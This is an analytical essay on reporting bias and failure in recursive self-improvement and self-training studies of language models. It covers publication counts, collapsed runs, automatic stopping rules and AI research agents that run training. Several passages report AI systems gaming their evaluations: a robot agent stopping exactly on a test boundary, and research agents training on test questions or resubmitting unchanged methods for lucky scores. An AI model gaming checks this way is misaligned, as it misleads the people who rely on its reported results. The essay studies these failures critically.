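The nearest measurement comes from Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They searched for papers on recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements are supposed to help it make further ones. By October 2026 they had found 114 studies that ran and evaluated such a loop, 90 of which used the term "recursive self-improvement" for their own system. Of those 90, one reported that its loop had not delivered the intended improvement, six reported mixed results, and the other 83 (92%) reported positive results.

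This is partly because a study had to claim an improvement to qualify, so the sample could leave out a paper that only documented a collapse. But the team excluded only seven records as analyses or evaluation studies. If all seven had been included and had reported failures, positive results would still make up 83 of 97, or 86%.

The positive papers also leave a lot out. Of the 90 studies, 66 describe a single run of the loop or don't give the number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether the result came from the only run or the best of several. Eleven report whichever checkpoint scored highest on the published benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that their census covers only what papers report, so it can't reveal the abandoned runs either.

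These counts are approximate because an AI assistant proposed most of the codes. When a person independently coded 30 of the studies, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. Only 34 of the 90 loops used a model judge or the agent's own judgment to guide training.

Papers with positive results also report some failures. In 24 of the 114 studies, gains on development tasks carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test. DataFoundry, a system that prepares training data, did best after two rounds, and its score on finance questions fell from 66.1 to 58.3 after a third. In six of the 24, however, the disappointing result came from a baseline, a stripped-down variant or a rejected candidate, not from the proposed method.

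One robotics project in the census published a full and informative account of its failure. Its loop accepted a new skill only after the skill passed several tests, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. One test checked whether the robot had come within a set distance of a point, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the boundary. According to the report, people also repaired the surrounding software about twice for every skill the loop accepted, a rate that few successful projects publish.

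### Machine learning for fluid equations

Researchers in another field have measured reporting bias more directly. Many teams train neural networks to solve the partial differential equations that describe how fluids move, aiming to do so faster than standard software. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared the speed of the two approaches. In 76 of them (93%), the researchers claimed that machine learning was faster. In four, they reported that it was slower, and in two, that performance was similar or varied.

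Of the 76 winners, 60 (79%) had beaten a weak baseline. A common mistake was to compare the speed of a low-accuracy neural solver with that of a very high-accuracy standard solver, which would also run much faster at low accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven.

They then looked for signs that researchers leave out bad results. In a random sample of the wider field, 232 abstracts mentioned results that were clearly positive or negative. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

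McGreivy and Hakim's main test compared the 76 winners with a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks. They argue that people who use these networks know them to be slower than standard solvers. The abstract mentioned relative speed in 61 of the 76 winners (80%), but in only 5 of the 60 sampled papers (8%).

I think this contrast is weaker than it looks, because a paper could enter the first group only if it compared speeds somewhere. In the second group, five of the seven papers that compared speeds did so in the abstract (71%), which is not far from the first group's 80%. It is more telling that 53 of the second group's 60 papers never mentioned a speed comparison, which their method would probably have lost. But some of those teams may have left it out because they cared about something other than speed. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias,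 not proof.

### Papers accepted before the results exist

In a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan and promises to publish the paper whatever the outcome. Lee cites a 2021 psychology study by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, which found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

Suppressed results may not account for the whole difference. Researchers choose the format themselves, and they may prefer it for risky ideas or for repeating doubtful experiments, which would lower the share of positive results anyway. But Lee also cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers had never written up about two-thirds of the null results. A search through rejected papers would have missed these results because they were never submitted to a journal.

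We can't infer how often self-improvement loops fail from the 93% for fluid equations or the 44% for registered reports. A psychology study usually tests a fixed hypothesis, whereas a machine-learning team can keep changing its method until it works. Nearly every finished machine-learning project may therefore succeed, even if teams publish all of them. In that case, the failures happen within projects, and counting papers can't reveal them.

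The fluid papers have the opposite limitation. In that field, a method fails when it performs worse than standard software, and most of the misleading papers relied on an unfair comparison. R-Zero's abstract was misleading without one, because it reported a real gain but left out the later decline.

The registered format is still a useful model, because it fixes the plan before anyone sees the results. Registering a training recipe, including its length and settings, would come much closer to testing unattended training than an ordinary paper does. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that registering studies in advance hasn't caught on in machine learning despite a workshop devoted to it, which they attribute partly to the field's pace and the flexibility researchers need. One exception in the census is MedForge-RSI, a project on detecting faked medical images. Its researchers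 registered their configurations in advance and found that the best result from a single run often failed to repeat with other seeds.

### Absolute Zero lists what didn't work

Some teams publish part of their record. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to invent small programming tasks and to solve them. A Python interpreter checked the answers, so the loop had ground truth that R-Zero lacked. The team's best 7-billion-parameter model rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. An appendix then describes approaches that didn't prove particularly helpful:

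| What the team tried | What they report |
|---|---|
| Adding tasks about predicting error messages | No noticeable change, and more computing |
| Building new programs out of earlier ones | No significant difference; the model often just returned the earlier program's output |
| Starting from a public set of coding exercises | Better coding at first, then about the same plateau, with lower mathematics scores |
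| Favouring recent programs as examples | "Potential collapse" |
| Rewarding complex programs | No separate result |
| Rewarding varied programs | No significant difference |
| Combining the rewards in four ways | Simple addition gave the most stable runs |
| Removing comments from programs | A significant drop in performance |
| Removing global variables | A noticeable drop in performance |

This is more than most teams disclose, and it could save another group weeks of work. The paper lists 500 training steps, and the team reports using the same hyperparameters for every run, which rules out tuning them separately for each one. The team also announced that it was releasing its code, models and logs.

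But the appendix gives no scores for any of these attempts. It mentions the possible collapse, which matters most for judging stability, in only half a sentence. A reader would need to know which model it happened to, at what step, how far performance fell, and whether it recovered, as well as how many runs used that setting, their seeds, and who stopped them and why. Without those details, "potential collapse" could mean a single failed run or a failure that happened every time. The remark about the most stable runs also lacks detail. It implies that the other three ways of combining rewards were less stable, but not by how much.

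The number of attempts matters even when none of them works. Chen and colleagues calculated what happens if a loop tests $N$ changes, none of which helps, and keeps a change whenever its noisy score beats the current best. The expected number of accepted changes is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

With 99 useless changes, the loop accepts about four of them on average. If the noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the apparent gain is about 5 points, although the expected gain on an unbiased fresh test is zero. In real loops the errors are often correlated because the candidates are scored on the same test questions, so these figures are a reference point and not an estimate for any particular system. Readers can't make even a rough correction without knowing the number of attempts.

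*Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement, recommends at least three training seeds scored on the same problems. In one of its own experiments, the third seed changed the finding. A team that had stopped after two would have published the wrong conclusion even if it had reported every run.

### Why some self-training papers disagree

A literature can look inconsistent because researchers ran different experiments, as well as because failures went unpublished. Some researchers report that language models improve by training on their own text, while others report that they get worse. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) noticed that the successes tended to come from strong models with carefully designed prompts or filters, and the failures from small models that trained on whatever they wrote.

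To separate these factors, they combined stronger models with the simple procedure. They took two open models from the OLMo-2 family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and had each write a billion tokens of text. The model trained on that text and then wrote the next billion, for three rounds. In one version it wrote from an empty prompt, and in the others it continued the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage sampled from its original training data. These are the average scores on six benchmarks:

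| Model and prompt length | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no prompt | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, no prompt | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The average fell in every round of every version, which would be unlikely if the changes were only noise. The losses are small, between 0.9 and 2.2 points over three rounds. Nakamura and colleagues call this model collapse, but it's far milder than what happened to the agent that answered "espionage" and 1.

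They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the original training data, it was higher after three rounds in all six versions, although the 13B model with no prompt had improved from 9.607 to 9.316 after the first round. Filtering the generated text by perplexity didn't improve the 7B model, and the best of three filters left its average at 59.9, where it had started.

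The training settings don't seem to be the cause. With the same settings and a billion tokens of real text from the models' later training stage, the 7B model rose to 60.6 and the 13B model held at 65.3. GPT-4o also rated the generated text as worse training material than the original, by a margin that grew each round. It chose the original over text the 7B model generated without a prompt in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three. A measure of the text's variety had no consistent link with the scores.

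Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the simple procedure itself causes the decline, and that successful self-improvement probably depends on people designing a pipeline that brings in outside intelligence. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that using a larger model isn't enough, but it has no condition in which the same models improve with a carefully designed pipeline.

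The loop had no judge and no reward, so its results provide little evidence of how fast an agent-judge loop would decline. But the study does give a good reason not to attribute every disagreement between papers to unpublished failures. A group that reports successes with a designed pipeline and a group that reports failures without one can both be publishing everything they found.

### When collapse is the finding

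Researchers also face pressure to publish failed runs. Since 2025, a collapse has been a publishable result, and the Self-Rewarded Training team moved theirs into the abstract. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) mainly studies runs that improve and then collapse. In that study, small Qwen models trained on five successive sets of coding problems, and an automatic grader supplied the reward.

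Karl and colleagues distinguish negative results in which a new method fails to beat existing ones from those in which an established method does worse than expected. They argue that the second kind is easier to publish, which fits the record on self-improvement well. A paper showing that R-Zero declines will interest readers because people already use R-Zero. If a team invents a loop and it collapses in the first week, the team usually publishes nothing, because the loop has no reputation to correct.

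Published failures therefore mostly involve a few well-known methods. R-Zero's decline appears in the original paper and again in later teams' experiments, but all of these reports concern a single method. Strange failures are probably also published more often than dull ones. An agent that replies "Happy Birthday." to a mathematics problem makes a memorable example, while it is hard to write a paper about a run that levels off after two rounds.

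Someone who counted published collapses could therefore overestimate how often majority voting fails and underestimate how often new loops fail. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because they affect different methods.

Some venues publish negative results. In 2024, Karl and colleagues listed two workshops. One, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", focused in 2023 on failures of large general-purpose models, and the other covered insights from negative results in language processing. An online journal for negative results had seen little recent activity. It is unclear whether the organizers of the 2025 and 2026 workshops on self-improvement or negative results ask for failed training runs.

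Even if they do, they will mostly attract failures that someone found interesting. To estimate how often runs fail, we would need the successful papers to report their failures too. The reporting standard that Chen and colleagues propose would partly achieve this by requiring every paper to give the number of candidates and seeds, how the team chose the reported checkpoint, and any repairs that people made. Chen and colleagues also recommend counting failed candidates and human work in the full cost of a loop.

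## Can a stopping rule or an AI agent replace the researcher?

Failed runs would matter less if a training system could detect its own failures. A person who stops a run is usually reacting to a measurement, and a program can react to the same measurement faster and at any hour. The collapse in PURE took only five steps. If simple rules could stop such runs in time, unattended training might end about as well as training monitored by a person, and published results would overstate stability only slightly.

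Researchers tested this in 2026, both with automatic stopping rules and with AI systems that ran whole training projects.

### Stopping when a round adds nothing new

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang and colleagues proposed ATRI (Adaptive Training Regulation via Information-gain) for loops like R-Zero. Its stopping rule needs no answer key and can be used without ATRI's extra weighting of unusual training examples. The rule is based on the assumption that once a round's questions and answers resemble those of the previous round, the model has little left to learn from the loop and further training does harm.

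After each round, the program does the following:

1. It trains a small language model, Pythia-160M, for one pass on the previous round's questions and answers. The small model starts afresh each time.
2. It uses the small model to score the text of both rounds. The cost of a text is its average negative log-probability per token, so text that the small model predicts badly has a high cost.
3. It subtracts the previous round's average cost from the new round's. The difference is the gain.
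4. It stops training once the gain has stayed below 10% of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

As a formula, the gain in round $t$ is

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}_{t-1}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}_{t-1}(D_{t-1})$$

where $D_t$ is the text of round $t$ and $\bar{\ell}_{t-1}$ is the average cost under the small model trained on round $t-1$.

Suppose the gain in round 1 is 0.40, which sets the threshold at 0.04. The next rounds might go like this (the numbers are invented):

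| Round | Cost of the previous round's text | Cost of the new text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.53 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 1.45 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 0.01 |

The gain drops below 0.04 in round 4, which raises an alarm. It is still below 0.04 in round 5, so training ends and the system keeps the round 5 model. If the gain in round 5 had been 0.06, the count would have started again.

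If the small model matched the previous round's text exactly, the gain would equal

$$\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of the text in round $t$ and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of variety. The gain therefore shrinks when the text stops changing and also when it becomes less varied. That makes it a sensible signal for a slow decline like R-Zero's, in which the problems became repetitive.

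But the gain measures how new the solutions are, not how good they are. When the Self-Rewarded Training agent switched to answers like "espionage" and 1, a small model trained on its earlier solutions would have predicted the new ones badly. The gain would probably have jumped during the collapse and fallen only afterwards, too late to help. None of the runs in Wang's experiments collapsed that suddenly.

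#### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues applied the rule to the six 15-round runs described earlier. STaR and SPIN are older self-training methods, and R-Diverse is a newer relative of R-Zero. The scores are percentages on a set of mathematics problems:

| Loop | Where the rule stopped | Best round | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 42.99 (round 4) | 42.99 (round 4) | 28.93 |
| STaR | 44.87 (round 6) | 45.43 (round 9) | 36.37 |
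| SPIN | 46.61 (round 6) | 47.55 (round 7) | 37.41 |
| Absolute Zero | 47.22 (round 7) | 48.27 (round 9) | 41.58 |
| R-Zero | 47.86 (round 8) | 48.74 (round 9) | 44.32 |
| R-Diverse | 48.36 (round 7) | 49.91 (round 8) | 45.47 |

The checkpoints chosen by the rule averaged 46.32, compared with 39.01 for the last round and 47.15 for the best one. The rule therefore achieved about 90% of the improvement over the last round that someone could have gained by using the test answers to choose the round. Stopping based on labelled validation questions did only slightly better, at 47.01. The rule's result is the best evidence so far that a program can replace a person in choosing the round without an answer key.

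The rule never stopped after the best round in these six runs. In five of them it stopped one to three rounds before it, with a score at most 1.55 points below the best. In two other loops, one on Llama 3.1 8B and one on coding problems, the alarm came one round before the peak.

The alarm came two rounds after the peak when the team switched a run from mathematics to coding but left the small model trained on mathematics. Retraining the small model on the first round of coding problems moved the alarm to one round before the peak. The rule normally retrains the small model every round, so this failure looks avoidable.

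False alarms are harder to judge because every loop in these tests eventually declined. A rule that stopped every loop after six rounds might also have looked good, but the team didn't include one in the comparison. They would also have needed loops that don't decline, such as R-Quest, to measure how often the rule ends a run that should have continued.

#### Where the 10% came from

Wang and colleagues call the threshold an empirical choice. They tried four values on Qwen3-4B-Base, using seven mathematics benchmarks with answer keys. Average scores were 53.18 with a threshold of 5%, 53.55 with 10%, 53.21 with 20% and 52.46 with 30%. The team adopted 10%, which scored highest, and used the same benchmarks for its main results. But the first three averages differ by less than 0.4 points, so the result doesn't seem to depend on choosing exactly 10%. Someone running a similar loop could probably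 reuse that threshold without any labels.

It's less clear whether the threshold would work when the judge is a language model. The ATRI loop used majority votes, and the team says it did not test the rule with a learned judge. A learned judge may reward new tricks for a long time, and each new trick would count as new text.

To continue past the stopping point, the team added questions from outside the loop, taken from public mathematics collections, which raised the average by another 2.12 points.

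### A rule that relies on test results

When training proceeds in rounds, a stopping rule has time to work, but some collapses happen within a few steps. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, by Jianzhe Lin of Meta, describes a run in which Qwen2.5-7B learned to write programs by reinforcement learning. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell nearly to zero by step 200. A program that checks code supplied the reward, so both the training and the stopping rule had ground truth.

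The main experiment consisted of ten training periods, called campaigns, of 20 steps each. In an ordinary run, each campaign started from the previous campaign's final model. Under the early-stop rule, each campaign started from the previous campaign's highest-scoring checkpoint and ran for only three steps more than that campaign had taken to reach its peak, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. For example, if one campaign peaked at step 7, the next would last 10 steps.

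After ten campaigns, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 22.2% of problems with the rule and 11.8% without it. The difference is uncertain because the results come from three seeds with the rule and five without it, and their 95% intervals overlap. A 3-billion-parameter model ended at 8.2% with the rule and 4.9% without it.

The rule recovered only part of the loss. In the larger model's runs with the rule, the peak score averaged 49.0%. The study reports a score of 25.0% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. If that score is comparable, the model was no better after ten campaigns with early stopping than before training.

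This is partly because the collapse was sudden. In the ordinary runs, about 78% of the fall from a campaign's peak to its end happened in a single step, which leaves a rule little time to stop training. The early-stop rule also used one campaign's peak to predict the next campaign's peak, and the two could differ.

Changing the training method to GRPO didn't solve the problem. With GRPO and the rule together, two of three runs ended about three points higher than the matching runs without the rule. The other run was solving about a third of the problems after nine campaigns, reached 35% during the tenth, and then fell to zero. The rule would have passed the 35% checkpoint to an eleventh campaign, but the tenth was the last, and the study scored the model from the end of it. An unattended system could have avoided that zero by releasing its peak checkpoint, if it had a reliable score for identifying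 the peak.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* also tested whether a language model could take over the tuning. Google's Gemini saw the scores so far and chose the learning rate and drift penalty for the next campaign. These were the scores after three campaigns:

| Who chose the settings | Python problems | C++ problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (settings unchanged) | 24.2% | 16.6% |
| A random draw | 21.7% | 22.0% |
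| Gemini | 15.2% | 15.8% |

With three seeds per method, the ranking could easily change. Still, there is no sign here that Gemini chose better than chance.

### A collapse that the usual measurements missed

A stopping rule can work only if it measures something that changes when performance falls. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) looked hard for such a signal in another kind of training and didn't find one.

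In their experiment, they trained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment, on 872 recordings of people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. A planning program then used the predictions to choose its actions. Unlike in an agent-judge loop, no judge graded anything, and the recordings never changed. But the planner selects actions with high predicted scores, including some whose scores are high only because the prediction is wrong. Training against a judge selects the judge's errors in a similar way.

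The researchers trained eight world models with identical code and different seeds. The landing score collapsed in five of the eight runs, even as validation loss, which measures prediction errors on recordings held out from training, kept improving. The hardware also affected the results. With one seed, the average landing score peaked at 99 and ended at −32 on one graphics card, but peaked at 168 and ended at 158 on another.

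Smolyanskiy and Shock then searched for a warning sign that required only the model and the recorded data. They took 27 measurements from 17 runs and summarized each in four ways, which gave 108 candidates. None predicted collapse better than could be expected by chance when testing that many. The best candidate had a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome in the original runs, but close to zero in 12 new runs.

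A fixed alarm did no better. With a threshold set using 19 runs, it caught two collapses in 13 later runs, missed seven and raised one false alarm.

Earlier versions of their paper claimed, based on a single run, that one of these measurements could pick good checkpoints without playing the game. They withdrew the claim when further runs contradicted it. ATRI's rule has much more support, since it worked on six methods and in two additional settings. But the team that chose its threshold also ran all the tests, so a trial by another laboratory would be valuable.

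Label-free signals can still be useful, such as the very short answers and jumps in KL divergence in some of the earlier collapses. With 17 runs, Smolyanskiy and Shock could also have missed a weak signal. They advise using a small amount of resources to play the actual game, which means returning to ground truth.

### AI systems that run the training

Researchers also choose data, write training code, compare versions and abandon ideas that don't work. A research agent, meaning an AI system that runs experiments on another model, can now do all of this. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave research agents a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. Each agent had to train the model to score as highly as possible, without starter code or human help. The 28 tasks paired each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, covering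 mathematics, science, coding, tool use, writing and health advice.

These are the average scores, with more weight on the harder benchmarks:

| Model tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 7.5% |
| Base model with a few worked examples in its prompt | 18.1% |
| Trained by the best research agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official versions trained by the developers' own teams | 51.1% |

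Adding worked examples to the prompt produced about two-thirds of the best research agent's gain without any training. Much of the early improvement on these tasks comes from teaching a base model to answer in the right format.

On narrower tasks, research agents sometimes beat the human teams. In ten hours on one GPU, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. That is impressive for so little compute, but the comparison favours the agent because Google was building a general assistant, while the agent had only that one test to improve.

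The research agents could recover from ordinary problems. In a run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 started a training job that would have taken almost 15 hours. When the job timed out, it cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and tried again. It later trained on 30,000 examples, and the trained model's coding score rose from 0 to 37.3%. Throughout the run, the agent checked versions of the model with the target benchmark's scoring program.

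Other research agents stopped too early. Some usually finished within two or three hours, and many stopped before ten hours when the team allowed 20. Results also varied widely between repeated runs. The models that GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained averaged 30.8% on the function-calling test, with a standard deviation of about 51 points.

*PostTrainBench* provides little evidence about agent-judge loops, because the research agents almost never ran one. They mostly trained models on worked examples. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, with a simple check for the correct answer as the reward. The results therefore don't show whether a research agent would notice a judge becoming too generous.

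The scores are also from early 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in its comparison. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that did better by adding structure to the research agent's work. One of them, AutoTrainess, supplies separate workflows for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging. *TrainExplorer* describes AutoTrainess's interfaces as incorporating human training expertise, so some of the later progress came from people.

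### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude research agents a problem posed by OpenAI: how to train a strong model with a weaker model's labels. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

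The research agents had no true labels in their workspaces, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. The server scored the predictions against the true labels, so those labels guided the choice of the whole method. OpenAI's team had refused to count the gain from using true labels even to choose a stopping point. Wen's team acknowledges that its test set had in effect become a validation set.

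Transfer to new data is therefore a better test. The most successful method also worked on mathematics and coding data, although the team allowed some retuning. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they extracted too weak a signal from the model, so a better implementation might do more.

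People also gave each research agent a different direction to explore. This sped up progress and raised the final score, because without assigned directions the agents settled on a few similar ideas.

That kind of guidance made little difference in a later study with a newer model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 research agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as runs without one.

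Each research agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The search stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores levelled off. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that improved from 0.60 to 0.90 would score 0.75. The evaluator combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model's result on every benchmark to score above zero. It also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. In the projects described earlier, people looked for that kind of damage themselves.

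The best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the research agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this biases the figure upwards and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

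In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best achieved 65% of the possible improvement on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some safety training from people, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit.

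These experiments are better evidence that AI can search for a good method than that it can keep a long run stable. The small models trained for only half an hour at a time, and the team didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In all three projects, research agents sometimes broke or gamed the rules, for example by training on test questions or repeating an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

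### What people still supply

Programs and research agents can now do much of the work that people do around a training run, but most of them depend on a score or a limit that people provided:

| Job | Who or what now does it | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a loop after a round | The rule from Wang and colleagues | The 10% threshold and the two-round wait |
| Stopping within a few steps | The rule in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* | Programming problems with an automatic checker, and the three-step margin |
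| Choosing data, methods and settings | Research agents | Benchmarks or an audit, scoring programs and time limits |
| Rejecting a model that has lost other skills | The evaluator from Chen and colleagues | The list of skills and the size of loss that counts |

The case for automatic supervision is strong where ground truth exists, as with the 174 labelled problems in Self-Rewarded Training, but the evidence is much weaker where it doesn't. ATRI's rule is the only one in the table that can run without ground truth, and its tests didn't include a language-model judge. Research agents have the same difficulty with faults that nobody has learned to measure because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they have no benchmark to improve against.

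## What the cases share and how large the overestimate could be

In each of the best-documented cases, a person, a preset limit or an outside measurement ended the run or picked the version that counted:

| Case | What stopped the run | What chose the checkpoint | Ground truth used? | Length behind the main result | What longer runs showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | A preset limit | Highest true task score | Yes | Five search rounds | None reported |
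| Self-Rewarding on Llama 2 70B | The team | Claude 2's comparisons | No | Two self-rewarded rounds | Of four similar loops, two declined and two kept improving |
| Meta-Rewarding | The team | The team, by an unstated method | Not stated | Four rounds | None reported |
| DICE | A preset limit | Last step of each round | No | Two rounds | A third round lost most of the gain |
| Self-Rewarded Training on DAPO | Accuracy on 174 labelled problems | The same accuracy | Yes | 400 to 600 steps | Collapse |
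| Majority vote, tuned by He and colleagues | One pass through the data | Nothing; the team followed whole runs | To compare settings | About 265 steps | Collapse at about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings |
| R-Zero | A preset limit | Round 3 for every model | Only to measure results | Three rounds | A fall in round 4, and a score below the base model's by round 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1's preference rewards | The team | Not stated | Yes, coding tests | 400 steps | Reward rose while coding fell in one plotted run |
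| PURE | Not stated | Best saved checkpoint | Yes | Varied | Collapse at step 365 in one run |
| R-Quest, from Li and colleagues | A preset limit | Best of five rounds on the reported tests | Yes | Five rounds | A level score through round 10 |
| Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model | The team | Not stated | Yes, in much of the reward | 750 steps | Most scores held or rose up to step 2,300 |

Several of the main results come from runs that ended close to where problems began. R-Zero's performance peaked in its third round, DICE's performance fell in the round after its headline result, and DeepSeek's team kept preference training short because longer training looked risky. Many of the decisions also relied on something the agent's reward could not provide, such as correct answers or another company's model.

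Ground truth in the reward seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee stability. Olmo 3 kept improving with automatic checkers supplying much of its reward, but PURE's run collapsed even with some true answers in its reward. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, a program graded the agent's code, yet under both training methods the 7-billion-parameter model lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical 20-step training period.

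The table doesn't give a failure rate, because the last column covers an unusual set of runs. Teams tend to continue a run when they want to explain a decline or show that a new method avoids one. Better estimates would require data on how often unattended runs collapse, how often people catch them, and how often teams publish the failures. Nobody has measured these rates across the field. Invented rates can still show which kinds of selection could hide many failures and which only a few, so the inputs in the calculations below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

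### Short runs

The easiest way for a loop to look stable is for the run to end before anything goes wrong. If the loop has the same chance $p$ of collapsing in every round, it survives $T$ rounds with probability

$$(1-p)^T$$

At $p$ = 20%, 51% of runs survive three rounds, but only 11% survive ten. About half the teams that ran this loop for three rounds would see no problem.

The same formula shows how little one success proves. A single run that survives three rounds rules out, at 95% confidence, only those values of $p$ that would have given it less than a 5% chance of surviving:

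$$p > 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 63\%$$

The result is therefore still compatible with a 60% chance of collapse in each round. Ten such runs, with 30 collapse-free rounds between them, would lower the upper limit on that chance to 9.5%. Getting it below 1% would take 299 collapse-free rounds.

That arithmetic treats every round as equivalent, which is reasonable only if the risk stays constant. In a loop like R-Zero, damage seems to build up. If a loop has no risk in the first three rounds and a 30% risk in each round after that, every run survives three rounds but only 8% survive ten. Running more seeds for three rounds would make the three-round result more certain but provide no information about round 4.

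Runs of the same recipe can also end the same way. When He and colleagues trained on 512 problems, all three seeds collapsed, and with 32 problems none did. Three seeds that agree this closely are better evidence about that recipe than one seed would be, but they aren't three independent tests of majority voting in general.

### Runs that people stop on a warning

Suppose that 60 of 100 runs would collapse if left alone, and that the people monitoring them stop 80% of these 60 in time. They stop 48 runs, and the other 12 collapse. Someone who took the observed 12% as the collapse rate for unattended runs would underestimate that rate by a factor of five.

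Statisticians call a run censored if it ends before its outcome is known. Standard methods for handling censored runs usually assume that they would have done about as well as the runs that kept going. This is reasonable if a run ended because another team had booked the computers, but not if people ended it because it was about to collapse. This problem is called informative censoring, and it also occurs in medical trials when patients withdraw because they feel worse.

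Suppose the warnings in the example all come shortly before the collapses. The standard method then excludes the 48 stopped runs and gives a collapse rate of 23% (12 of the remaining 52), while the true rate is 60%.

Dropping the assumption leaves only a range. If the watchers also stopped 10 of the 40 stable runs by mistake, 58 runs would have unknown outcomes, and the collapse rate could be anything from 12% to 70%. A team could narrow this range by keeping the good checkpoint for its own use and letting copies of a few stopped runs continue. Say it picks 12 of the 58 at random, and 10 of them collapse. The estimate for all 100 runs is then

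$$12 + 58 \times \tfrac{10}{12} \approx 60$$

Twelve continued runs would recover the right answer here, though with so few, another random pick could easily give 50 or 70.

### Settings chosen from several

If a share $q$ of settings keeps a loop stable and a team tries $n$ independent ones, it finds at least one stable setting with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ = 20% and ten settings, the chance that at least one is stable is 89%. A paper about a stable setting can be accurate, and someone who reuses that setting on the same model and data should also get a stable run. But a system that has to pick its own setting at random would get a stable run only 20% of the time.

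Short runs also make it harder for the team to tell which settings are stable. Suppose 20% of the settings are stable and each of the others has a 20% chance of collapsing in each round. All of the stable settings and 51% of the unstable ones would pass a three-round test, so only 33% of the settings that pass would be stable. With a ten-round test, 70% would be.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to make this kind of search visible. A team reports the best result that a reader should expect from one trial, from two, and so on up to the number the team ran. If $F(v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or less, and $F(v^-)$ is the share that scored below $v$, the expected best of $n$ trials is

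$$\sum_v v\,\big[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\big]$$

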